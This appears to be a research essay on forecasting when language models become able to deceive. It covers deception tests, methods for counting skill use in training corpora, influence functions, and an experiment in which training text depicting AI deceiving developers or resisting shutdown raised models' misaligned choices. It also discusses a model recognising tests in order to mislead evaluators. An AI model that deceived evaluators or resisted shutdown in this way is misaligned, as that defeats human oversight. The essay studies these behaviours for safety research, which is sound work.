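Listeners may have been wrong from the start, so the score compares what they believe after the model is asked to be honest with what they believe after it is asked to deceive them. Suppose the hull is rotten and buyers begin with a 60% belief that it is sound. After they talk to the model, that belief is 10% if researchers asked it to be honest and 85% if they asked it to deceive. The 75-point difference measures how much the model can mislead listeners when it tries. A model that was willing to deceive but unable to would score near zero.

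The model must also know that what it conveys is false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) checks this by asking a model, in a separate conversation, how likely its earlier answer is to be true. When models had been told to deceive, they gave their answers an average rating of 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the data set. The ratings were less clear for answers that seemed deceptive without any instruction to deceive, at 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for ordinary answers. Deception is therefore easier to distinguish from honest error when it has been openly requested.

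Researchers could repeat this test on saved versions of one model throughout its training, using the same listeners each time. Post-trained models may refuse to deceive, and base models do not reliably follow requests, so researchers would have to give base models a transcript to continue, with the seller's private notes at the top. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked to deceive became up to 31% more deceptive than under ordinary instructions. However, they assumed a naive listener who nearly always trusts what the seller says, and a model needs little skill to deceive such a listener. A harder test would include buyers who had read a surveyor's report or who expected a trick, and would check whether the model changed its story to suit them.

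### Describing a lie and telling one

The frequency view has a good case here, because text contains many lies. Novels and plays depend on them. Negotiators overstate the other offers they have, fraud reports quote what swindlers told their victims, and players of games such as Werewolf and Diplomacy deceive one another in writing. The 2025 survey adds propaganda and manipulative advertising. Hagendorff's brief explanation for his results was that training data contains descriptions of deception, which models can use once they are large enough.

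Dialogue in which a character deceives someone gives a model practice at combining the components of deception. When a murderer in a novel answers a detective, the model has to predict the answer from the murderer's position, and it will do better if it keeps track of what the murderer did, what the detective has found out and what the murderer fears. The combination therefore has a use frequency of its own, which may not be very low. If models learn the ability mainly from lines like these, developers could forecast it by counting them, without having to understand its parts.

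The reply is that describing a lie differs from telling one to a particular listener. A fraud report might say that a man told investors their money was in government bonds. To predict that sentence, a model needs to know what swindlers typically say, but nothing about these investors. Even for the murderer's answer, the model only has to match what the novelist wrote, and the novelist has already decided whether the detective will believe it. The model's loss is the same whether or not the lie would have fooled anyone. A real listener has knowledge and doubts that no author chose, and may ask an awkward question. Transcripts of negotiations and games come closer to this situation, since they record real listeners responding to the liar, but they are presumably a small part of any corpus.

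The difference could change a forecast a lot. Suppose that knowing how people lie helps a model predict one token in 10 million, but that only one in 50 of those tokens depends on what a particular listener knows. If the model needs 100,000 examples to learn either skill, it would learn to produce typical lies after a trillion tokens, but would need 50 trillion to learn from examples how to fit a lie to its listener. A developer who based a forecast on every lie in the corpus would therefore predict when the model learns the first skill, which is the less dangerous one.

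ChatGPT's results fit this picture, since it seems to have learned the usual thing to tell a burglar and gave the same answer when the burglar was expecting it. GPT-4 did much better once it reasoned step by step, probably because it could then apply what it had learned about beliefs to the particular burglar. Instead of 50 trillion tokens of examples, a model that can do this needs the components and a way to combine them. On the composition view, the ability would appear once the model had learned whichever of these takes longest.

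Reinforcement learning could also supply or assemble the ability, because a reward, unlike the pretraining loss, can depend on what a listener comes to believe. The 2025 survey describes agents that learned to mislead human observers in this way. Abdulhai and colleagues instead rewarded a model for leaving its listener with accurate beliefs, which reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Reversing the sign of that reward would presumably produce a more skilful liar, no matter how few lies the corpus contained.

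## How a corpus could be measured for the frequency of a skill

The forecasts so far have used invented figures for how often training text requires an ability. To replace them, a developer would have to count the tokens that a model predicts better because it has the ability. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the three abilities behind deception. Several existing tools do something similar, but most count something other than these tokens.

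### Mention, display and need

Text can mention a skill, display it or need it. These passages show the difference for false beliefs:

| Relation to the skill | Passage |
|---|---|
| Mention | Most three-year-olds fail the false belief task. |
| Display | "She has no idea I moved her keys," said her brother, laughing. |
| Need | Anna came in, still wearing her coat, and went straight to the **drawer** |

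A model can predict the sentence about three-year-olds from what psychology textbooks usually say. The brother's remark displays the skill, because he is keeping track of what Anna knows. But if the story has already described him moving the keys in secret, a model can predict most of his words from grammar and the plot. Predicting the word "drawer" requires the skill if the keys are now on the shelf, but a search for words about knowing, thinking or being mistaken would miss that passage because it contains none.

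Only tokens that the skill helps to predict count towards its use frequency, and they may be a tiny part of the text that displays it. Suppose a 100,000-token novel follows a husband who wrongly suspects his wife. Almost every page displays his mistaken belief, but perhaps only 50 tokens are easier to predict for someone who keeps track of it. A researcher who counted the whole novel would overestimate the use frequency by a factor of 2,000, and would forecast that a model needs only 1/2,000 of the text it really needs.

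### Counting phrases

The easiest method is to search the corpus for a phrase, which shows how many times it occurs and where. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this fast enough for training corpora. Its program sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase end up side by side, like words with the same opening letters in a dictionary. To count them, the program only has to find where the block begins and ends. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens of public text, and a count in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

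A search for "has no idea" finds the brother's remark but misses Anna walking to the drawer. The passages that are easiest to search for may even be the ones that need the skill least. Rivière and colleagues and Trott and colleagues found that models treat the word "thinks" as a hint that a belief is wrong. Passages containing the word therefore require less belief tracking.

Phrase searches are more useful for finding tokens that can be predicted without a skill. For each token in a sample of human writing, Liu and colleagues took the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred somewhere in 360 billion tokens of other text, and looked at what followed it there. This gave the true next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, rising to over 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. A model that had memorised the corpus could predict all these tokens without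 any understanding of beliefs, so a researcher could leave them out of the count. But real models cannot memorise everything and may use the skill on some of these tokens, so leaving them all out could make the count too low.

### Labelling pages

A language model can label text by its meaning, but running a large one over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. The researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a model that needs less compute, then on 80,000 from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They used the classifier to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens and measure the share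 in each category.

Rare categories were merged so that each category covered a reasonable amount of text. Mathematics became part of science and technology, and recipes became part of tutorials. Passages that depend on a false belief would not have their own category in such a scheme.

Other classifiers label something closer to a skill. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) extended a scheme that rates pages on properties such as depth of reasoning. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 14 million pages, then trained smaller models on those labels. Their fastest classifier reads at most 512 tokens of each page. Its accuracy was 7.5% lower than the slower model's overall, but 17.4% lower for document type, which depends on the whole page. A false belief can depend on events much more than 512 tokens apart, as when a thief empties a safe in chapter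 two and the owner reaches into it in chapter nine, confident that it is still full.

Even if every page were labelled perfectly, a researcher would still have to find the tokens within the labelled pages that require the skill to measure how often it is used. A page that displays a false belief may contain ten such tokens or none.

### When almost every hit is a false alarm

When a skill is rare, even an accurate classifier can greatly overestimate its frequency. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains a passage that needs the skill, and that a classifier flags 95% of these pages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of the others (its specificity). In a corpus of 10 million pages, 100 contain such a passage. The classifier flags 95 of them, along with about 10,000 pages that do not contain one. The share of pages flagged is about 100 times the true share, and fewer than one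 flagged page in 100 is a real case.

In principle, a researcher can correct for this. If q is the flagged share, the true share is

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, q is 0.00100949, and the formula gives back exactly one in 100,000. But it works only if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. The table shows the results when the real specificity is 99.9% but the researcher assumes slightly different values.

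| Specificity the researcher assumes | Estimated real cases per 100,000 pages |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −9.5 |
| 99.899% | −0.05 |
| 99.9% | 1 |
| 99.901% | 2.1 |
| 99.91% | 11.5 |

An error of a thousandth of a percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Researchers would have to check the classifier's labels on over a billion pages to get the standard error down to a tenth of the true share.

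*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) shows how such corrections fail even for much more common categories. The classifier detected 19 values, such as security and achievement, in news articles and party manifestos. With the usual cutoff for flagging a sentence, it found 39% too few mentions of values, and with a cutoff tuned for the standard accuracy score, it found 28% too many. Correcting for the error rates brought the total close to the truth but exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of up to 3.9, because the correction assumed that the classifier made errors at the same rates in both. Among sentences without one of the values, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% in manifestos but only 2.8% in news. A classifier for false beliefs would probably also have different error rates on novels, court records and code, so the measured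 frequency of the skill could be too high in a corpus with more fiction.

For a rare skill, it is more practical to read everything the classifier flags. A small team can manage about 10,000 pages. If the readers find 95 real cases and the classifier catches 95% of all cases, the sample contains about 100, regardless of the classifier's specificity. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier caught only half the cases, there would be 190 instead of 100, which would roughly halve the forecast amount of text rather than change it a hundredfold.

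### Working back from what a model can do

Training-data attribution starts from something that a trained model can do and looks for the text that taught it. The exact test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how much less likely a given answer becomes. Since nobody can retrain a large model millions of times, researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d)

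Here g(a) and g(d) are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the model's final parameters. A document gets a high score if the parameter changes that make the model better at predicting it also make the answer more likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and scored 5 million documents for their influence on the model's responses. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, and the influential documents tended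 to show how to do the calculation. When a question asked for the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, but most factual questions did not share influential documents in this way. Researchers could use the same comparison to test whether theory of mind is one skill. If it is, the documents that help a model say where Anna will look should also help it answer questions about a misinformed colleague or a deceived detective. If each task depends on different documents, it would make little sense to measure one frequency of use for all of them.

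Ranking the whole corpus with this method takes about as much computation as pretraining, even for a single question, so Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If a skill helps on one token in 100 million, a sample that size contains only about 25 uses. The scores also decline gradually down the ranking, with no obvious cutoff between documents that use the skill and the rest.

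Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the right text. They removed all the sentences they could find with a grammatical pattern, retrained a small model and looked for test sentences that only the original model got right. For each of these, they checked what share of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. With the best methods, the share was up to 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". Simply ranking training sentences by the words they shared with the test sentence found the reflexives every time.

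Sindlinger and colleagues' test requires that particular examples carry the pattern, rather than the pattern emerging from an interaction between examples. They chose patterns for which this seemed plausible. If the composition view is right, deception does not meet this requirement, so influence functions may do worse on deception than they did on grammar.

Text can also teach a mechanism without obviously using it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the text that builds induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. In small Pythia models, the most influential text included repetitive LaTeX and XML, the markup languages of scientific papers and data files. Excluding at most a tenth of the training samples, chosen for their influence, delayed the heads, but they eventually reached about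 the same strength. Excluding the same number at random had almost no effect. The heads still improved noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The most influential text therefore affected how fast the mechanism formed, but other text could also form it.

### Counting uses inside a trained model

The remaining methods run a trained model on ordinary text and examine what happens inside it. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by clustering tokens with similar gradients, and the sizes of these clusters can serve as frequencies. Their sample of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs to compare. To expect 100 uses of a skill that helps on one token in 100 million, a researcher would need 10 billion tokens, which have about 50 billion billion pairs. Starting from a few dozen known uses and searching for tokens with similar gradients would take less computation.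 However, this is almost the same as the simplest of the three influence functions that Sindlinger and colleagues compared, which leaves out H and was the least reliable.

A researcher could also take an internal feature that seems to represent mistaken beliefs and measure how often it is active. This takes little compute, because the model processes the text only once. But the rate depends on how finely the dictionary of features divides the concept. A feature can also be active without affecting the prediction. It might be active throughout a chapter in which a husband suspects his wife, though the information is needed to predict only a few words. The rate would then overstate how often the information is needed.

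Disabling a mechanism comes closest to measuring use frequency as defined. The researcher runs the model on the same text twice, first normally and then with the mechanism switched off, and counts the tokens whose loss is higher in the second run. This takes less computation than training on that text, so a large developer could use a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Rare skills are hard to measure this way too, because switching off any part of a network slightly disturbs unrelated predictions. If a skill is needed on one token in 100 million, but the loss rises above the cutoff by accident on one token in a million, the accidents will outnumber the real uses by 100 to one. Switching off random parts of the same size would show roughly how many accidents to expect, but subtracting them requires the same precision as correcting for a classifier's errors.

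The count also measures use of a mechanism, which may not correspond to the ability. Disabling the attention heads that stories about beliefs share with Python code would raise the loss on both, so the count would measure how often the model uses a general divergence detector. On the composition view, that is the more useful number if the detector is the slowest component to learn. Other parts of the network may also partly replace the disabled heads, which would make the count too low. Finally, a damaged model differs from one that never learned the skill, which would have had all of training to find simpler rules that work almost as well.

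### Changing what a corpus contains about AI

Researchers can also change how often a kind of text appears in training and observe the effect on the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems to test whether models behave worse because their training text describes AI behaving badly.

The researchers first wrote a list of terms to filter the corpus. A page failed the filter if it contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or if it combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of misbehaving AI and similar conflicts, and accepted many false alarms, so that figure does not measure how common such text is. For example, the list flagged a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course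 and briefly discussed war between humans and another intelligent species.

The researchers then trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used the unfiltered corpus and another used the filtered one. The other two used the unfiltered corpus plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems making misaligned choices, such as deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown, for one version and refusing to do so for the other. They included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

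Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had generated documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, but not for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
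| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the aligned examples was large and carried over to situations the added documents did not cover. The effect of the misaligned examples was much less impressive, since guessing between two actions would give 50%, and the rate of misaligned choices did not change on questions without matching documents. Identical post-training reduced the differences, but the model with aligned examples still did best. After post-training, the model with misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because post-training can more easily target behaviour that a model has seen often.

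The timing of the misaligned examples mattered more than their quantity. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of them through training produced the 51% rate. When the researchers instead added about 500 million such tokens during a final billion tokens of training, the rate rose to 73.5%. A forecast based only on the frequency of such text in the whole corpus would have ranked these two results in the wrong order.

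As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment measured propensity, meaning which action a model would choose, and not whether it could carry out a deception. They also gave the experiment's questions to GPT-5.2, which made misaligned choices less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned model would. It presumably understood the questions equally well in both cases. The researchers' general ability tests covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, but none of the abilities behind deception. The models trained on unfiltered and filtered text scored almost the same on these tests.

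### The matching experiment for competence

To study competence, researchers could use the same design but vary how often predicting the text requires an ability, then record when each model acquires it. Linguists already run similar experiments on grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the method filtered corpus training. Researchers train otherwise identical models on corpora with and without a certain kind of sentence, then compare what the models can do.

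Removing a pattern from the training text does not always remove the ability. In models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the largest amount they used, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in a negative context reduced accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. But *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports that models could learn the rare construction in "a beautiful five days" from related, more common ones. Models can also learn only part of a pattern. In *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), small models learned the grammar of "let alone" but scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4.1. An experiment on deception would likewise need separate tests for whether a model can produce a typical lie and whether it can fit one to a particular listener.

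False positives that would ruin a count do little harm in an experiment like this, because the filter still removes little unrelated text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used filters for two grammatical patterns. The researchers accepted some false positives to be thorough, but the filters removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of sentences. The hypothetical classifier for false beliefs would remove 95% of the relevant pages and only 0.1% of the rest.

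This makes it possible to test the frequency view without knowing any use frequency. Suppose that researchers train one model on the full corpus, one on a corpus from which they have removed half the flagged pages at random, and one from which they have removed them all. They replace the missing text with other pages of the same kinds. If the classifier catches 95% of the uses, about 52% of them remain in the second corpus and 5% in the third. The frequency view then predicts:

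| Flagged pages removed | Uses remaining | Tokens needed, relative to the full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| Half | 52% | 1.9 |
| All | 5% | 20 |

If the composition view is right, the delays should be much smaller, as long as the component abilities remain common in other text. Researchers would test each model at regular intervals during training on its understanding of false beliefs and its ability to deceive when openly asked. They would need several random seeds and a control model trained on a corpus with the same number of unflagged pages of the same kinds removed. Tice and colleagues report a figure of roughly $35,000 per model, so twelve models (four corpora with three seeds each) would cost about $420,000.

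The 95% figure is the weak point, because a classifier can easily catch 95% of the pages that explicitly describe a false belief and still miss most of the tokens that a model can predict only by tracking one, such as the word "drawer" in a story that never mentions what Anna knows. If enough of these tokens remained in the corpus, the ability would appear at the usual point in training, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that its frequency did not matter.

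Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could take an easier first step on situational awareness by testing whether the model trained without text about AI knows less about what a language model is and what it can do. If it did equally well, it must have learned this from AI text the filter missed or inferred it from other knowledge.

### A protocol for false beliefs

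A direct count seems most feasible for one narrow part of theory of mind, predicting what a character with a false belief will do or say. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of 10 billion tokens from a public corpus, and write down what will count as a use before reading any of it.
2. Hide several hundred known uses in the sample, written in varied styles, to measure how many the later steps miss.
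3. Run a cheap classifier over the sample and keep the highest-scoring 1%.
4. Have a strong model mark every word in the remaining text that depends on a mistaken belief, and write a second version of the passage in which the character knows the truth.
5. Compare the probability that the strong model gives the marked word in the two versions, and keep the word only if it is clearly less likely in the second.
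6. Discard words that a phrase search, or a model that fails false belief tasks, predicts just as well.
7. Have people check every remaining case, then correct the total for the share of hidden uses that the procedure missed.

Comparing the two versions helps distinguish words that take the skill to predict from words that only show a character using it. If Anna sees her brother move the keys, "drawer" should become much less likely, while most of the brother's dialogue should hardly change. Both versions keep words such as "thinks", so the hints from these words should largely cancel out.

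Suppose the procedure finds 250 genuine uses and recovers 80% of the hidden examples. The sample then contains about 312 uses, or one in 32 million tokens. The Pythia and OLMo 2 results would fit a threshold near 400 billion tokens for passing false belief tasks. A model would then need about 12,500 uses to learn the skill, rather than the 100,000 assumed so far. With a measured value, researchers could try to forecast a harder skill, such as predicting what Anna's brother thinks she believes, and publish the forecast before a model acquires it. They would have to assume that the harder skill takes the same number of uses to learn, which conflicts with the composition view.

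### Finding uses of a skill that no model has

The protocol depends on a strong model that can already reason about false beliefs. It can therefore be used to study how earlier models learned the skill, but it can't warn developers about an ability before any model has it, which is the main purpose of a forecast. The other precise methods have the same problem, because a mechanism must exist before anyone can disable it, and influence functions can only trace answers that a model is able to give.

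People could replace the strong model for abilities they have themselves. Once the classifier has cut the sample to 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read it all, which is roughly two and a half years of full-time work. People can recognise a mistaken belief or a cleverly fitted lie, but they cannot reliably judge how much either one helps a model predict the next word.

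Human readers are much less useful for finding text that situational awareness helps a model predict. A person would see nothing unusual in a page that a model could predict better if it knew how developers had removed duplicates from its corpus. Situational awareness may also help in ways that nobody has thought of, and a count cannot include those.

The use frequency can also fall as models grow, because it depends on which phrases and simpler rules a model has already learned. A count made with today's models could therefore be too high for the next generation, even on the same corpus.

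Researchers can measure how serious the circularity is by recreating it with a skill that models already have. They would estimate the use frequency of false belief reasoning with only models that fail false belief tasks, for example by extrapolating from how often text requires simpler skills, such as tracking where objects are or what a character has seen. Then they would compare the estimate with the count from a model that passes. An estimate within a factor of two of that count would give some reason to try the method on abilities that no model has yet, while an error of a factor of 100 would suggest that such forecasts have little value.

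## Whether joint onset can be forecast

Even an accurate count of uses would let developers forecast only one ability at a time. To deceive an evaluator, a model has to recognise the test, work out what the evaluator believes and find something misleading to say, all in the same conversation. Developers would therefore want to forecast the joint onset, the point at which a model first passes a set score on a task that needs all three. The composition view implies that this is difficult, because a model that must get every part right can go from succeeding rarely to succeeding routinely while improving only moderately at each part.

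### What separate scores imply about joint success

Suppose researchers test a model for each of the three abilities on the same 100 scenarios, and it succeeds in 90 of them each time. The number of scenarios in which it shows all three abilities depends on how much its failures overlap. If it fails the same ten scenarios every time, the number is 90. If it fails a different ten each time, with no overlap, the number is 70. If the failures are independent, the number is about 73.

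For three abilities with the same success rate p, the joint rate must lie between

max(0, 3p − 2) and p

and it equals p³ if they are independent.

| Success rate of each ability | Lowest joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 67% | 0% | 30% | 67% |
| 60% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 6% | 40% |

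The range is widest when each ability works about two thirds of the time. It is narrow for a model that has nearly mastered all three, but by then a warning would probably come too late.

This uncertainty also affects forecasts of the onset. If the pass mark for the joint task is 50%, a model might reach it when each ability works 50% of the time, or not until each works 83% of the time. If each ability improves by ten percentage points whenever training computation doubles, the second case requires 3.3 more doublings than the first, or about ten times as much computation.

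Testing abilities in pairs would help narrow the forecast. Suppose each of three abilities works in 60% of scenarios, and researchers find that two of them work together in 50%. All three must then work together in between 10% and 50% of scenarios, instead of between 0% and 60%.

These limits assume that a model succeeds if and only if it has all three abilities in a scenario. But a model can have all three and fail to combine them, as GPT-4 did with Hagendorff's forewarned burglar. It can also exceed the upper limit by telling a stock lie to a trusting listener, which doesn't require tracking beliefs.

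### Order, date and level

A developer could try to forecast three things about an ability. The first is its order relative to other abilities, such as whether models will pass false belief tasks before they can recognise disguised tests. The second is the date it appears, measured in training tokens, computation or calendar time. The third is its level, meaning the score a particular future model will get. A developer could predict the order correctly and still be wrong about the date by a factor of ten.

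Researchers have found that models learn simple tasks with words and facts in a fairly stable order. They have also forecast scores on general capability benchmarks to within about ten percentage points, and forecast when one simple mechanism appears in very small networks. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when strategic misrepresentation would emerge, its place in the learning order, or its level, and then checked that forecast against a later model.

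### The order in which 91 tasks appeared

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether language models learn tasks in a consistent order, and whether they learn composite tasks after the simpler tasks that make them up. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. They made most of the 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates the Spanish "hola" to "hello" and reverses it to give "olleh".

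The study tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved versions of each from at most the first trillion tokens of training. It defined a task's onset as the point when a saved version first scored 80% on it. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying and simple pronoun tasks first, followed by changing letters to capitals, changing word forms and translating. They learned harder and composite tasks last.

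Models learned skills in a similar order even when their training text was very different. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a corpus oriented towards code, yet their orders correlated at 0.87. This counts slightly against the frequency view, since the skills are presumably needed at different rates in the two corpora. But plurals and capital letters may be common enough in both that the difference doesn't matter.

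Some of the agreement comes from the scoring. The researchers gave every task that a model never learned the same place at the end of that model's order, so a task too hard for all the models counted as agreement. Many of the word-reversal tasks stayed near zero throughout.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. This count includes ties, which makes it more favourable to the composition view. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter, and the choice of test items may explain them. The simple task was to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while some composites required the first letter of a single word.

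The order was much less stable when the researchers defined onset relative to each model's own best score. The average correlation fell to 0.53 with the mark at half of the best score, and to 0.50 with the mark at 80%. For Pythia-1.4B and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the correlation was 0.72 with a fixed pass mark of 50% but only 0.09 with the relative one. The researchers prefer fixed marks because a weak model whose best score is 10% reaches half of it at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. Developers worried about deception would also want a fixed mark.

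These tasks are very different from deception. Each has a short, definite answer, and the researchers knew the parts because they had built the composite tasks. Researchers do not agree on a list of parts for deception. In the study's closest tasks, a model must work out who "she" refers to in "Alice told Bob that she would be late", or whether a passage implies a claim about who was first to receive some apples. None requires the model to keep track of someone's mistaken belief, to know anything about itself or to adapt its answer to a listener. The study therefore makes it more plausible that the abilities behind deception appear in a stable order, but it does not indicate what that order is.

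### Predicting the curve of an untested task

The researchers also tried to predict how a model's score on a composite task changed during training without using any of its scores on that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave correct answers. They then predicted the composite task's score curve by combining the curves of other tasks, with weights that depended on how similar those tasks' internal activity was to the composite task's.

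On 26 composite tasks, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape. The average error in the score was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

The predictions were worse when the researchers used only the curves of simple tasks. The average error rose in all nine models tested, from about 11 points to 24. R² fell in seven models but rose slightly in the other two. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was 0.86 despite an error of 24 points, because R² doesn't measure whether a predicted curve with the right shape is too high or too low. An error that large would matter a great deal when forecasting when a score will pass 80%.

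This is good evidence that compositions are hard to predict from their parts. The researchers could predict how the model would learn a composite task much better if they had also seen it learn other composites. To do the same for deception, a developer would need the learning curves of related composite tasks, such as bluffing in a game or keeping a surprise party secret.

In its present form, the method also cannot predict when a new ability will arrive. It needs examples that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task, and it predicts each point on a curve from other tasks' scores at the same point in training. It is still useful for studying how abilities develop, because it reconstructs part of a model's training history.

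### Why test scores are hard to predict

Scaling laws forecast average loss well, so developers could try to forecast a future model's loss and convert it into a test score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. Developers could measure the relation between loss and score in small models and extend it to a large one.

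However, many tasks do not follow a simple relation. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on minor choices. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved smoothly while another's did not, although both groups trained on the same public corpus. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

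In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. They tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how strongly training computation correlated with the result of each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score. The first step was the probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. On a benchmark of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions passed that level when the right answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed choices. The correlation weakened further when the result was converted into right or wrong.

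Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It chooses correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the three wrong answers, but wrongly if it gives all 0.6 to one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as of the right one. Differences in how probability is divided among the wrong answers do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong answer to another can change the score without a matching shift elsewhere.

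False belief tasks have the same weakness. In the story of Anna's keys, a small model might give "drawer" a probability of 0.30 and "shelf" 0.20, and pass. A larger one might give them 0.40 and 0.45, and fail, although it gives the correct word a higher probability than the small model does. A forecast based on use frequency covers only the probability of the correct word, so even if it were exactly right, it would not determine when a model passes the test.

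Choosing a smoother score solves only part of this problem. The Brier score had removed some apparent jumps in ability, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did little to restore the relation between scores and computation, because it also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts a trajectory instead of using a fixed formula, but still describes reliable prediction of such scores as a challenge.

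### Forecasting the level from general capability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts a future model's general capability from its release date, then uses that to predict its score on a particular benchmark. This approach uses neither loss nor training data. It assumes that general capability rises in a straight line over time and that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises.

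They checked the method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error for leading models was 8 percentage points when they measured general capability from other benchmarks, and 9.5 when they used ratings from people comparing two models' answers. If a score is rising by 30 points a year, an error of 9.5 points shifts the predicted date of passing a given mark by about four months, which would be accurate enough to be useful.

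Using the second measure, they forecast that by January 2026 leading agents would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software development test, with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available one. They also forecast scores for cybersecurity and AI research, but not for deception or situational awareness.

Extending the method to those abilities would be harder. Pimpale and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that a single measure of general capability accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Safety benchmarks have less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them across 134 models and found that one factor accounted for 47% of the variation and three factors for 77%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between safety benchmarks for AI agents and did not infer a common safety factor.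 Two of those benchmarks were negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was close to zero (0.02) in a larger set of 18.

Many of these benchmarks measure what models tend to do, which may explain part of the difference. The ability to deceive might correlate more closely with general capability, as scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset partly did.

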